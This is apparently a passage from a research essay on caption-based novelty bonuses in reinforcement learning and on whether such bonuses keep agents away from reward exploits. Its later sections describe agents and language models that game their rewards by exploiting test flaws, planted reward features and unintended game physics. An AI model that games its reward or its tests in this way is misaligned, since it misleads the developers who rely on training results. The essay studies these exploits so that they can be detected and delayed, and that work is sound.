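The difference from caption novelty is easiest to see in the count formula. A model of interestingness in effect multiplies the bonus by its own verdict:

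b(s) = I(L(s)) / √N(L(s))

Here I is 1 if the model rates the caption as worth pursuing and 0 otherwise. A state can have a unique caption and still receive no reward. This happened in Crafter, where making a wooden pickaxe is a distinct achievement, but Codex never suggested it, so ELLM never rewarded it. Du and colleagues warn that an omission like this can permanently prevent an agent from learning a key skill.

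A state can therefore go unrewarded because its caption doesn't distinguish it from others, or because the model rates its caption as dull. But the model can also reject novelty that a count-based bonus would reward, and may well rate "you kick the kitten" as not worth pursuing.

Other systems turn such judgments into a reward function that the agent can use at every step. Motif learns this function from a language model's choices between pairs of game messages, and SENSEI learns it from a vision-language model's choices between pairs of images.

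### Novel to whom?

The strongest theoretical support comes from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). Under its definition, a system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds new and interesting, so whether a system qualifies depends on who is observing it.

A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be inventions, research papers or successive versions of an agent. An observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

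- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is still to come.
- Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the past always makes the next artifact easier to predict.

E denotes the expected value. A television showing static fails the novelty condition, because once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise, later frames are no harder to predict on average. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new kinds of noise fails the learnability condition, because seeing the earlier kinds doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

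What counts as interesting depends on how the observer measures error. In an example from Hughes and colleagues, a research student may ignore a paper's font but study its method closely. An observer that measures error only on captions treats all states with the same caption as the same artifact, so differences between them can never count as novel. Defining novelty in language therefore means choosing one of many possible observers.

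On this view, every measure of novelty assumes some observer's point of view. Even a count of raw states assumes an observer to whom every pixel matters. Hughes and colleagues describe humans as the pre-eminent observers and suggest building a "proxy observer" into the system to guide it towards what people would find novel and learnable. They cite OMNI as early evidence that language models can do this.

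But the definition allows any observer, so it doesn't imply that a human-like one is right. Hughes and colleagues say they left this open deliberately. They argue for a human observer separately, on the grounds that people want artifacts that are valuable to people and can't oversee what they don't understand. These are good reasons to want the results of exploration to make sense to humans, but they don't show that an agent learning a particular task should ignore what a human would ignore, since the task reward may depend on those details.

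Even if humans are the right judges of a system, the guide inside it doesn't have to resemble them. Hughes and colleagues' first example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. It counts as open-ended for human experts because, by playing against itself, it kept finding strong moves that they would rarely have played but could learn from. A guide that favored moves people find promising might have steered it away from some of these moves.

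A system can also satisfy a human observer without having explored thoroughly. Hughes and colleagues point out that other researchers later found ways to beat programs of the same type, using strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. These weaknesses had persisted through years of games that experts found novel and instructive. They write that novelty and learnability "give no guarantee of coverage".

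They allow that all reasonable observers might eventually agree on which systems are open-ended. This would happen if the observers' predictions all approached Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that no computer can fully carry out. But two observers who predict equally well can still care about different features, and no agent trains long enough to rely on agreement in the limit.

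In practice, a language model that doesn't change also differs from the observer in the definition. The observer learns from every artifact, whereas OMNI has to tell its language model what the agent has mastered. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a successor in which language models write new environments in code, has too many tasks in its archive to fit in one prompt. The model that invents a task is given only a small batch of earlier ones, so a second model of interestingness compares each new task with the most similar ones in the archive.

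### Comparing language models with what mathematicians select

Whether a language model is a good stand-in for a human observer is partly an empirical question. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) tests this on theorems, where people leave a record of what they consider important. The main source is a set of 237,115 theorems from Mathlib, a library of mathematics written for the proof checker Lean. Mathematicians single out some of these theorems by marking them as the main results of a file (3,205 cases), including them in curated lists such as "100 theorems", or referring to them by name (1,684 cases).

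Gangloff then asks what predicts these choices. One candidate is a set of 15 features that a program can compute as soon as someone has proved the theorem, such as the length of the statement and the number of hypotheses. Another is a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, which rates each theorem from 0 (a routine lemma) to 9 (a famous landmark) without seeing its name. The scores below are the probability that a predictor ranks a theorem people singled out above one they didn't, within the same subfield. Guessing would score 0.50.

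| What ranks the theorems | Main results | Curated lists | Named results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in later proofs | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Depth of the chain of earlier results | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language model, shown the statement | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| All 15 features | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Features and language model together | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

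The language model beats each individual measure in the table, which supports Zhang and colleagues' view that no simple formula captures what is interesting. But a weighted combination of simple features does at least as well. When the language model was also given the proof, it matched the combination on main results and named results, and beat it on curated lists. Gangloff attributes this to its knowledge of the canon, the results that mathematicians teach, survey and list as landmarks. That knowledge will probably help least in places people haven't yet written about, which is where an exploring agent most needs help.

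The study also gives some evidence that there is a common human standard to learn. A single set of weights on the features kept 91–99% of the predictive signal for each of the three kinds of choice. The language model was slightly better at picking out the results that authors state in their introductions on papers posted after its release than on older papers (0.70 against 0.67), so it was not only remembering papers it had read.

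The judge did less well on two harder tests. For 1,467 of the theorems that people had singled out, Gangloff had a language model write dull variants, such as special cases and weaker versions, and kept those that a program could prove. With trivial variants removed, the judge ranked the real theorem first in 45% of cases, against 26% for guessing. This task is harder than the one in OMNI, where the model only has to notice that two tasks are nearly the same, not say which is better.

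The other test concerned definitions, which mathematicians value mainly for what they make possible later. The judge scored only 0.55 at picking out the main definitions, while a measure of later use scored 0.68. Exploration has a similar problem. In Crafter, Codex overlooked the wooden pickaxe, which matters because the player needs it to mine stone.

Gangloff used two language models from 2024 as judges, so stronger models may do better. A more basic limit is that the study measures agreement with people, and Gangloff says that agreement within one culture doesn't make a judgement objective. The library contains only theorems that somebody thought worth writing down, so the study can't show how a judge would treat a valuable result of a kind that no mathematician would think to state.

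Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, come closer to that case by including problems written by language models. They first asked 63 people and 12 language models to rate how interesting they found a small set of problems based on school mathematics contests. The models' average ratings accounted for 48–78% of the variation in people's average ratings. That is high, given that one half of the people's ratings accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's.

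Individual ratings matched less well. Ratings varied much more from person to person than they did across repeated answers from most models. The models' ratings of interest also closely followed their ratings of difficulty. In models built for extended reasoning, difficulty ratings accounted for at least 90% of the variation in interest ratings, compared with 47% on average for a person. A model of interestingness that rates this way would tend to send an agent towards whatever is hard.

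The agreement largely disappeared when people rated problems that language models had written. The best model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's ratings, which was not statistically significant. Models that matched people well on human-written problems did no better than other models on these. OMNI's kitchen experiment and OMNI-EPIC both depend on judgements of model-written tasks, because language models both write the tasks and choose among them.

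## The argument that unnamed states go unexplored

A captioner determines which states count as the same, and a model of interestingness determines which captions count at all. Either can leave a state with almost no bonus. From this one can build an argument that language-guided agents miss things that matter:

1. The language bonus for a state depends only on the state's caption.
2. Some states have no caption, share one with states that differ from them, or have one that a model of interestingness rates as dull.
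3. In some of these cases the difference matters, because the best policy for the task depends on it.
4. Nothing else brings the agent to these states often enough for it to learn from them.
5. So the agent leaves them largely unexplored, and training ends with a worse policy than it could have found.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* states the core of this argument when it warns that an agent "may fail to be rewarded for exploring some relevant aspect of the environment" if the features behind its bonus leave out something important. The conclusion follows if all four premises hold for the same state, but how often they do is an open question.

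### A corridor with a gap in the wall

Suppose a hundred corridor tiles share one caption, which the agent has encountered 10,000 times. The agent now steps for the first time onto a tile where it could walk through the wall.

If the bonus counts visits to each tile, it is 1/√1 = 1 for the new tile and roughly 0.1 for each of the other 99, which have about a hundred visits each. If the bonus counts captions, it is 1/√10,001, or about 0.01, for the new tile, the same as for any other tile in the corridor at that moment. L-NovelD and some other designs give a bonus for a caption only the first time it comes up in an episode. In those designs the bonus for the new tile is exactly 0, because the same caption already came up as the agent walked along the corridor to get there.

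This is also why designers want captions. If the agent paced the corridor until it had visited every tile a hundred times, it would receive a total bonus of about 1,859 with separate counts and about 199 with a shared count, so the shared count gives it much less reason to linger. But lowering the bonus for the 99 ordinary tiles this way also lowers it for the odd one.

Most working systems combine the caption bonus with a state-based one, and then the result depends on how they combine them:

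| How the designer computes the bonus | New tile, familiar caption | New tile, new caption |
|---|---|---|
| Count tiles only | 1 | 1 |
| Count captions only | 0.01 | 1 |
| Add the two with equal weight | 1.01 | 2 |
| Add the two, with ten times the weight on captions | 1.1 | 11 |
| Count tiles, but pay only if the caption is new this episode | 0 | 1 |

With equal weights, the agent earns about half as much for the gap in the wall as for a new event that has a name, so the bonus favours named things but still rewards unnamed ones. The argument applies in full to the last row, which is the kind of design that Henaff, Jiang and colleagues tested in 2022.

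The state bonus helps only if it singles out the tile, which it does here because the example counts tiles. In a 3D world where every camera angle is a new image, a bonus based on image counts would be about 1 almost everywhere, and the odd tile would get no larger a bonus than a new view of a blank wall. The state bonus is therefore a weaker safeguard in the environments where captions are most attractive.

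### Silent, merged and undervalued states

In MiniGrid, the captioning program issues a message only when the agent completes one of a few actions, so most steps have no caption. A designer can give these steps no bonus or treat the lack of a caption as one more caption. The choice makes little difference, because a caption shared by most steps soon has such a high count that its bonus is close to zero.

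A merged state has the same caption as states that differ from it. People describing a scene leave out much of what they see (reporting bias), but designers also merge states on purpose. An unidentified scroll in NetHack has a made-up label such as "zelgo mer", and within one game all scrolls with the same label do the same thing. Mu and colleagues removed these labels to limit the number of messages, so an agent that picks up a scroll gets the same caption whether the scroll is useful or harmful. In their lists of messages, nearly every monster in the lava-crossing tasks is "the enemy". Neither choice did obvious harm, since none of their tasks requires the agent to read a scroll and the monsters in the lava-crossing tasks all require much the same response. In the full game, both distinctions can determine whether the player survives.

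An undervalued state has its own caption, but the model of interestingness gives it a low rating, as when Codex never suggested making the wooden pickaxe in Crafter. A more detailed captioner wouldn't help here, because the caption is already distinct. Merged states share a caption, so a more detailed captioner would help. A better model of interestingness couldn't distinguish them if the caption were its only input.

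### The same outcome by another route

The argument also applies to behaviour. The total caption bonus over an episode depends only on the sequence of captions, so two ways of acting that produce the same sequence earn the same bonus. If the captioner describes only completed events, the bonus doesn't measure what the agent does between them. Discounting makes a later bonus worth less, so training favours the quicker of two routes, but the agent earns nothing extra for trying a new route. A captioner that describes each action can distinguish some of these routes, but only as finely as its vocabulary allows.

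Quest-Medium, one of the MiniHack tasks, depends on an unnamed way of fighting. The agent must kill several monsters before it crosses a river of lava. If it runs into the room and fights them all at once, it soon dies. According to Mu and colleagues, it has to lure them into a narrow corridor and fight them there. The messages they list cover hits, misses and kills but don't mention the corridor, so a kill there gets the same caption as a kill in the open.

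Most of the agents learned the task anyway. AMIGo and L-AMIGo both scored 1.00 and L-NovelD scored 0.97, although the interval around L-NovelD's score runs from 0.00 to 1.00. NovelD, which has no language bonus, scored 0.00. The captions do ignore how an agent fights, but the successful agents probably learned the right way because an agent that fights the wrong way dies early, collects no more bonuses and never reaches the task reward. The omission should matter more when two ways of acting lead to the same captions and the same survival, and differ only in something that nobody has described or rewarded.

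### What embeddings change

A count treats two captions as either the same or different. Tam and colleagues instead computed a bonus from embeddings, so that novelty is a matter of degree. Hou and colleagues call this kind of bonus similarity-based.

How much this reduces the merging depends on what the designer embeds. If the designer embeds the caption text, two corridor tiles with identical captions have identical embeddings, so they are still merged. If the designer embeds the image, the tiles are usually a small distance apart. Suppose the bonus is the distance to the nearest embedding from earlier in the episode, two corridor tiles are 0.05 apart, and the first sight of a bathtub is 1.0 away from anything in memory. The bonus for the new tile is then 0.05, which is five times its bonus under the caption count but a twentieth of the bathtub's, and 10,000 visits to the other tiles don't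 reduce it.

The actual bonus rewards small differences less than this. Tam and colleagues kept the original NGU method's minimum distance, below which two embeddings count as identical, and its maximum similarity, beyond which the agent earns nothing. If the embeddings of the two tiles differ by less than the minimum, the bonus treats the tiles as if they had the same caption.

Embeddings also place different captions close together. Mu and colleagues note that once a prediction network has trained on "go to the yellow door", its error on "go to the red door" may fall as well, so a caption can lose some of its bonus before the agent first encounters it. No embedding of an image can distinguish two tiles that look alike. If the wall with the gap looks like every other wall, the agent has to touch it to find the gap.

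### When merging is harmless

Merging states is a problem only if the difference between them matters to the task, and there is an exact theory of when it does. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) distinguishes five ways of grouping states, according to what the states in a group must have in common. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same researchers, restates the results. In the table below, the value of an action is the total task reward the agent can expect after taking it, with later rewards discounted. Q-learning is a standard method for estimating these values from experience.

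| What all states in a group must share | Is the best policy over groups also best for the real states? | Does Q-learning over groups lead to the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, and chances of moving to each group | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action, under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the estimates may never settle |
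| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

The first row is the strictest. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) defines it so that two states may share a group only if every action earns the same reward in both and is equally likely to lead from either state to each of the other groups.

The grouping in the last row fails even though the agent should do the same thing in every state of the group, because the agent also has to decide whether to go to those states. Suppose two rooms share a caption, and in both the best action is to open a chest, but one chest holds 10 points and the other holds none. An agent that plans over captions might value either room at the average, 5. If it can get 6 points somewhere else, it goes there and never collects the 10.

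Walsh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid world whose states have four variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. The colour affects only the penalty for an action that is never worth taking, so an agent can ignore it and still plan perfectly. Grouping states by best action and value keeps both coordinates and drops the colour and counter. Grouping them by best action alone also drops one of the coordinates, and planning then goes wrong.

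In the corridor, whether the shared caption is a problem depends on what is behind the wall. If the task reward is there, the odd tile has a different best action from its neighbours, and the caption fails every test in the table. The gap doesn't change the best policy if there is only an empty cupboard.

Almost any caption would fail these tests if they were applied strictly, though. Even ordinary corridor tiles differ in value, because some are closer to the exit. The theory is strict because it describes an agent that plans or learns over the groups themselves. Most of the agents in this literature receive the full observation and use captions only to compute the bonus. Such an agent can still learn to act differently on two tiles with the same caption, but the bonus doesn't reward it for discovering that it should.

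### Compact and sufficient features

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* lists three requirements for the features behind a bonus. They should be compact, sufficient and stable, where stable means that they don't change much during training. Tam and colleagues adopted the first two. In the theory's terms, compact features produce few groups, and sufficient features produce groups that don't mix states with different best actions or values. A frozen captioner is stable and usually compact, but it may not be sufficient.

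Tam and colleagues conclude that language is both compact and sufficient. Their experiments support this only for the tasks they tested, and they note that useful groupings depend heavily on the task. For example, using tools requires knowing what objects can do, but navigation doesn't. The caption "You are looking at a fire hydrant in a park" is sufficient for an agent that has to find a hydrant, but not for one that has to return to a particular park. A captioner that was sufficient for every task would have to describe everything, so its captions wouldn't be compact.

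However, keeping all the information in a state isn't enough to make exploration work well. Raw pixels leave nothing out, but *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* reports that curiosity based on them worked poorly in every environment where it compared features. Features from a random network may lose important information, yet agents that used them collected more game reward than random play in 70% of Atari games, without receiving that reward in training. With features trained to predict the agent's own actions, the figure was 75%, although those features may omit whatever the agent can't directly affect. Atari games are visually simple, so features that lose information may work there but fail in more complex environments. Still, showing that captions leave something out doesn't show that agents would explore better with more detail.

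Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare (2018), in *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction*, put a price on this trade. They studied an agent that plans over groups and receives a count-based bonus for each group and action. States may share a group if their rewards, and their chances of moving to each group, differ by no more than a tolerance η. They proved two results:

- For any η between 0 and 1, there is an environment where the best policy over groups is not quite the best for the real states.
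- If the grouping distorts values by at most some amount g, the agent comes within 3g of the best possible value on all but a limited number of steps. The bound on that number grows with the square of the number of groups, not of the number of states.

Merging every hundred states into one therefore divides the bound by 10,000, if nothing else changes. That is well worth doing when the states are nearly identical, but the corridor's tiles are not. Walking into the wall keeps the agent in the corridor on 99 tiles and takes it out on the hundredth. The probability of leaving differs by 1 between that tile and the rest, so no tolerance below 1 allows them to be grouped together.

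Ali Taïga and colleagues also compare the two ways a bonus can be wrong. If it is too large, the agent wastes time, and a bonus twice the right size quadruples the bound on the number of poor steps. If it is too small, exploration can "fail altogether", because the agent may never try some action often enough to learn what it does. The shared caption makes the odd tile's bonus a hundred times smaller than the tile's own count would. So when a designer can't tell whether two states belong together, it is usually safer to keep them apart. But an agent that treats every frame of television static as a separate state never runs out of new states to visit.

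### Reaching unnamed states anyway

The argument's weakest premise is that the agent won't reach unnamed states without a bonus for them. The bonus gives the agent no reason to seek or avoid these states. In the corridor, the odd tile earns the same as any other tile and carries no penalty, so the agent may still step on it by chance or on its way to something else.

Rewards on the far side also make the tile valuable. If the room behind the wall has a caption the agent hasn't met, the agent earns a bonus of 1, one step after leaving the tile. With a typical discount of 0.99 per step, the learned value of moving through the wall is about 0.99, even though the agent earned almost nothing for reaching the tile. If the room contains task reward, a single accidental visit can start the learning, and the task reward doesn't fade with repetition as a bonus does. In City, agents looking for new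 sights covered more ground for a similar reason, although the captions didn't identify places.

In MiniGrid's three versions of the locked-door task, the agent must unlock the door with a key and then put the key down before it can pick up the ball. Mu and colleagues list the messages that a successful run needs, and none of them describes putting down the key. There are messages for putting it next to something, but the task doesn't require that. L-AMIGo and L-NovelD still scored at least 0.88 on all three versions. "Put down" is one of only seven actions, and once the agent has tried it in front of the ball, it can reach an event that has a message.

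Random exploration works much less well when a discovery takes several unnamed steps in a row. An agent that chooses at random among seven actions needs about 7 tries to take one particular action. To take five particular actions in a row, with no caption or reward along the way, it needs about 7⁵, or 16,807, tries. If each action produced a new caption, and the agent could reliably return to the last captioned state, it would need about 35. Mu and colleagues report that in most of their tasks, random exploration never earned any task reward. The argument is therefore strongest for discoveries that lie several unnamed steps away from anything with a name or a reward.

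Chance visits to unnamed states can also become rarer as training goes on, because an agent that has settled on a route through named events will seldom leave it. *GameBoyWorlds* reports that each of its curiosity-driven agents tended to converge on a single high-reward trajectory, so the researchers ran exploration in successive rounds to find a wider range of behaviour.

Because an agent's time is limited, it can learn to avoid an unnamed region that carries no penalty if it could earn more reward elsewhere. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, curious agents received no penalty for dying and no signal that an episode had ended. They still learned to stay alive, because death sent them back to the start of the game, where they could already predict what would happen. In a few games, curious agents scored lower than random play, which the paper attributes partly to a weak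 connection between the task reward and what the agents were exploring.

The result for the alarm machine described by Viteri and colleagues depends heavily on the time limit. If the agent runs forever, every policy collects an infinite total bonus and averages zero per step, so a count-based bonus ranks all policies equally, including those that find out whether the alarm will ever ring. With any finite limit of 64 steps or more, the policies with the highest total bonus all choose the display instead. The proof concerns policies that are already optimised. An agent that is still learning tries many things that such a policy wouldn't, so it may come across the answer during training even if the bonus later trains it not to look.

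## The argument that language-defined novelty keeps agents away from exploits

If an agent paid for new captions rarely reaches unnamed states, it should also rarely reach the exploits among them. From this one can build a hopeful argument:

1. Many exploits depend on something odd that the designer didn't intend and the captioner doesn't mention.
2. Training can reinforce an exploit only after the agent has stumbled on it.
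3. A bonus for new captions draws the agent towards named events, which leaves less time for everything else.
4. So the agent stumbles on these exploits less often, and perhaps not at all before training ends.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 cases where AI systems surprised the people who built them, includes an example from a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The seekers used ramps to jump over walls, and the hiders found that pushing a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. A captioner would probably describe every attempt as "pushing a ramp". After the first few pushes, a caption bonus would give the hiders almost no reason to try another angle, whereas a bonus for new positions would keep rewarding them for it.

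Dharna and colleagues also suggest that exploits tend to be odd because designers expect an agent to approach a task roughly as a person would, and so leave out rules that no person would need. An agent whose exploration follows human descriptions might break fewer of these unwritten rules.

### How much rarer an exploit has to be

Suppose the agent has the same chance p of stumbling on an exploit in every episode. The chance that it does so at least once in N episodes is

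1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN)

The table starts from a chance of 1 in 100,000 per episode and a training run of a million episodes.

| How much rarer the bonus makes the exploit | Expected encounters | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rarer | 10 | above 0.9999 | 0.97 |
| 10 times | 1 | 0.63 | 0.004 |
| 100 times | 0.1 | 0.10 | below 0.0001 |
| 1,000 times | 0.01 | 0.01 | below 0.0001 |

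Making the exploit ten times rarer isn't enough, because the agent still finds it more often than not. But the reductions multiply when an exploit takes several steps. If it needs three steps in a row with no caption or reward to support them, and the bonus makes each step ten times rarer, the exploit becomes a thousand times rarer.

The last column matters because one lucky episode may not change the policy enough for the agent to repeat it. If the agent needs five encounters to learn the exploit, even a tenfold reduction almost rules out learning it. This supports the hopeful argument, although the factors of ten are only illustrative and p will change as the agent learns.

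Experiments on language models that learn to write code support part of this reasoning. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs in which a model could earn full reward by solving a programming problem or by exploiting a flaw in the tests. They define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step where at least half of the sampled answers use the exploit. Onset could come earlier when the model made more attempts at each problem, which is consistent with more attempts giving a rare exploit more chances to appear. However, a model that used the exploit more often before training sometimes took longer to reach onset, so an exploit's initial rarity doesn't by itself determine when it will take over.

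### Delay versus removal

Making an exploit harder to find doesn't reduce its reward. Suppose the intended solution earns a task reward of 1 per episode and the exploit earns 1.2. The intended solution also triggers one captioned event, which adds a bonus of 1/√N on the Nth visit, with a weight of 1, while the exploit triggers none. By the 25th visit the bonus has fallen to 0.2, and after that the exploit earns more in total. With ten captioned events along the intended route, this happens after 2,500 episodes, which is early in a run of a million.

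A bonus that renews every episode doesn't fade this way. Du and colleagues' ELLM, for example, rewards each suggested goal once per episode. If the exploit leaves no time for those goals, a large enough bonus could outweigh the exploit's reward throughout training. But the same bonus would also outweigh the reward for a good solution that the language model never suggested.

Some designers want a bonus that never changes which policy is best. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the result of Ng, Harada and Russell so that designers can convert any bonus into a form with this guarantee. An agent that has learned a best policy therefore won't neglect the task to collect the bonus. But if an exploit is the best policy under the task reward alone, it remains the best policy with the bonus added.

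Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) gives direct evidence that rarer exploits take longer to learn. A small language model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden reward for using a particular word. The word "forgotten", which appeared in 7.81% of stories before training, reached half of them after 11 training steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7%, still climbing, when the run ended at step 100. The company concludes that training can amplify any exploit, however rare, and that rarity only slows the process.

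That conclusion goes further than the data. Each training step used 128 stories, so even "Tuesday" would have appeared about once every five steps from the start. A word with a starting chance of 1 in 100,000 would have had only a 12% chance of appearing in the run's 12,800 stories. The experiment shows how training amplifies exploits that the model already produces occasionally, but the hopeful argument is about exploits that the agent may never produce.

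A delay can also last longer than the training run. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and tried to get Qwen 3 models to learn the exploits. The models learned to exploit the tests very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The group never reached high rates of exploitation in any run it could feasibly study.

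Delaying an exploit gives a designer who is watching for it more time to train the agent before stopping. Deng and colleagues used a simulator to choose the order in which a model saw its training problems. Compared with four ordinary orders, the chosen ones postponed the onset of exploitation by 96.6% on average, and the model's rate of honest, correct answers before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Delay works as well as removing the flaw if the designer stops training before the agent finds the exploit and never trains on that reward again. An agent can still find the flaw if training continues or someone reuses the reward for another agent.

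### Exploits that captions help an agent find

The argument applies only to exploits that captions leave out. Another case in Dharna and colleagues' collection is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent received the game's score as its reward. The agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it outscored human players by 20% on average. A captioner would probably mention hitting a target, so a caption bonus would have encouraged the agent to hit its first few. Only the repetition is unusual, and by the time the bonus for hitting targets had faded, the agent would already have discovered that they score points.

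An exploit may also be easier to learn when it is close to something useful. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model on scores from a judge and added a bonus whenever an answer had one planted feature. They compared when the model began to exploit each feature with how strongly the feature was associated with good answers early in training, as measured by an odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in bad answers.

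| Feature that earned extra reward | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

These runs used an instruction-following task, and three runs on medical questions showed the same ordering. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers it accompanies. By the same logic, an exploit that lies on the way to a captioned event should be easier to find, even if no caption describes the exploit. But the model never began to exploit the feature in two of their eight settings. They attribute this to the feature's rarity, which fits the hopeful argument.

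### A better explorer reaches more of everything

Captions can also lead an agent to exploits it would otherwise never get near. Suppose an exploit requires getting through a locked door and then taking an odd step on the other side. If a caption bonus makes the agent a thousand times more likely to get through the door, but ten times less likely to take the odd step once there, the exploit becomes a hundred times more likely overall. This is plausible because random exploration never earned any task reward in most of Mu and colleagues' tasks.

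Evidence that stronger agents exploit flawed rewards more goes back at least to Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built four environments with flawed rewards and varied the agents' abilities, including model size and training time. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse at the real goal. In some cases, performance on the real goal dropped sharply once agents passed a certain level of capability, so a weaker agent's good behaviour was little evidence that a stronger one would behave well.

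Dharna and colleagues reject a similar hope, that models trained on human knowledge would approach tasks as people do and so avoid exploits. One of their reasons is that human knowledge also makes agents better at searching. In the cases they collected, Motif found an exploit in NetHack that earlier methods had missed, and a Minecraft agent trained on human play collected rewards for items it hadn't really crafted.

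Exploring less can even cause reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on text versions of small grid worlds designed to study safety. The models were competent enough from the start to find a rewarding shortcut, and they settled on it before discovering the safe policy. A caption bonus could have the same effect if the shortcut consists of named events and the safe policy doesn't.

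A supporter of the hopeful argument can accept all of this and still hold that captions suppress one class of exploits, those that need several unnamed steps and aren't close to anything with a name. The benefit then depends on how many exploits are of this kind and how far the agent would have explored without captions.

### What a clean training run shows

The same omission that keeps an agent away from an exploit also makes the flaw harder for the designer to detect. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 50% chance that the reward contains an exploit, which the agent would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding per episode without the bonus. The agent then trains for a million episodes without finding one. If the bonus doesn't suppress the exploit, the probability that it exists drops below 0.01%, because the agent would almost certainly have found it. If the bonus makes finding it ten times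 less likely per episode, the probability that it exists is still 27%. If the bonus makes finding it a hundred times less likely, that probability falls only to 47.5%.

A designer who doesn't allow for this may trust a flawed reward and use it again, perhaps with a larger model or a different bonus. EleutherAI's results show how much good behaviour can understate a model's abilities. After the group fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, the model found about 35% of the exploits of 13 other kinds when prompted to look for them. Without that instruction, it exploited fewer than 5%.

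A designer can reduce this risk by looking for flaws rather than waiting for the agent to find them. In separate work, EleutherAI estimated the chance of exploits that were still too rare to observe. The estimates were too low by orders of magnitude early in training, but their trend correctly separated the kinds of exploit that later emerged from those that didn't. The group had not yet tested the method in reinforcement learning runs.

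### Harmless inventions

An unnamed action can be an exploit or a harmless invention, and a caption bonus can't distinguish them. Dharna and colleagues describe a different filter with the same problem. Designers of simulated walking robots often end a trial when the robot's torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. When one group removed this rule and searched for as many ways of moving as possible, the robot fell over and learned to propel itself with its hips, its feet barely touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues call this gait an exploit, but they also say that such rules suppress solutions that work. Whether the gait counts as a flaw or an invention depends on whether the designer wanted the robot to walk or just to get from one place to another.

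Go players learn from an early age to play moves like Move 37, AlphaGo's most famous, only on the third or fourth line of the board. AlphaGo played it on the fifth. A designer may accept losing inventions like this when an exploit could do serious damage, but accepting that loss makes less sense in a research project whose purpose is to find something new.

### Where the predictions differ

The two sides expect different results when agents explore an environment with known exploits.

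| What to measure | If captions suppress exploits | If captions mainly make agents better explorers |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes before the agent first meets an exploit with no caption | More than with a state-based bonus | About as many, or fewer if named events lead towards the exploit |
| Effect of giving the exploit's steps their own captions | The agent meets it much sooner | Little change |
| Exploits found as the agent gets better at the task | Mostly ones with captions | More of both kinds |

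These comparisons need to use the episode in which the agent first encounters the exploit, because onset, as Deng and colleagues define it, also depends on how fast the exploit spreads after that. Wang and colleagues treat finding an exploit and amplifying it as separate properties, and a caption bonus might affect only the finding.

Researchers need another test to tell whether the bonus removes the exploiting behaviour or only delays it. They can start some episodes one step away from the exploit. If the bonus only delays discovery, the agent should learn the exploit about as readily as an agent trained without captions. If the bonus also makes the exploit less worthwhile, the agent should keep returning to named events even after collecting the exploit's reward many times.

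## What captioners leave out: the evidence

A bonus for new captions may neglect states that matter if the captioner leaves them out. Most of the evidence on what real captioners leave out comes from outside reinforcement learning. Some researchers have compared photographs with the captions people write for them, and others have tested whether vision-language models detect bugs in video games. Human captions leave things out in a pattern that models trained on them may learn, while the gaps in a hand-written captioning program depend on its programmer.

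### Why people leave things out

Reporting bias, the gap between what is there and what people mention, is large even for ordinary photographs. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (Ferraro, Mostafazadeh and colleagues, 2015) gives a rough early estimate from 500 photographs that crowd workers had labelled in detail. On average, a photograph contained about 8 main objects and a caption mentioned 2.7 of them. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) examines which objects captions omit, using 73 kinds of object in COCO, a large collection of captioned everyday scenes. Captions mentioned the most neglected kind only about half as often as it appeared. For many kinds, most of the unmentioned objects were small or medium-sized.

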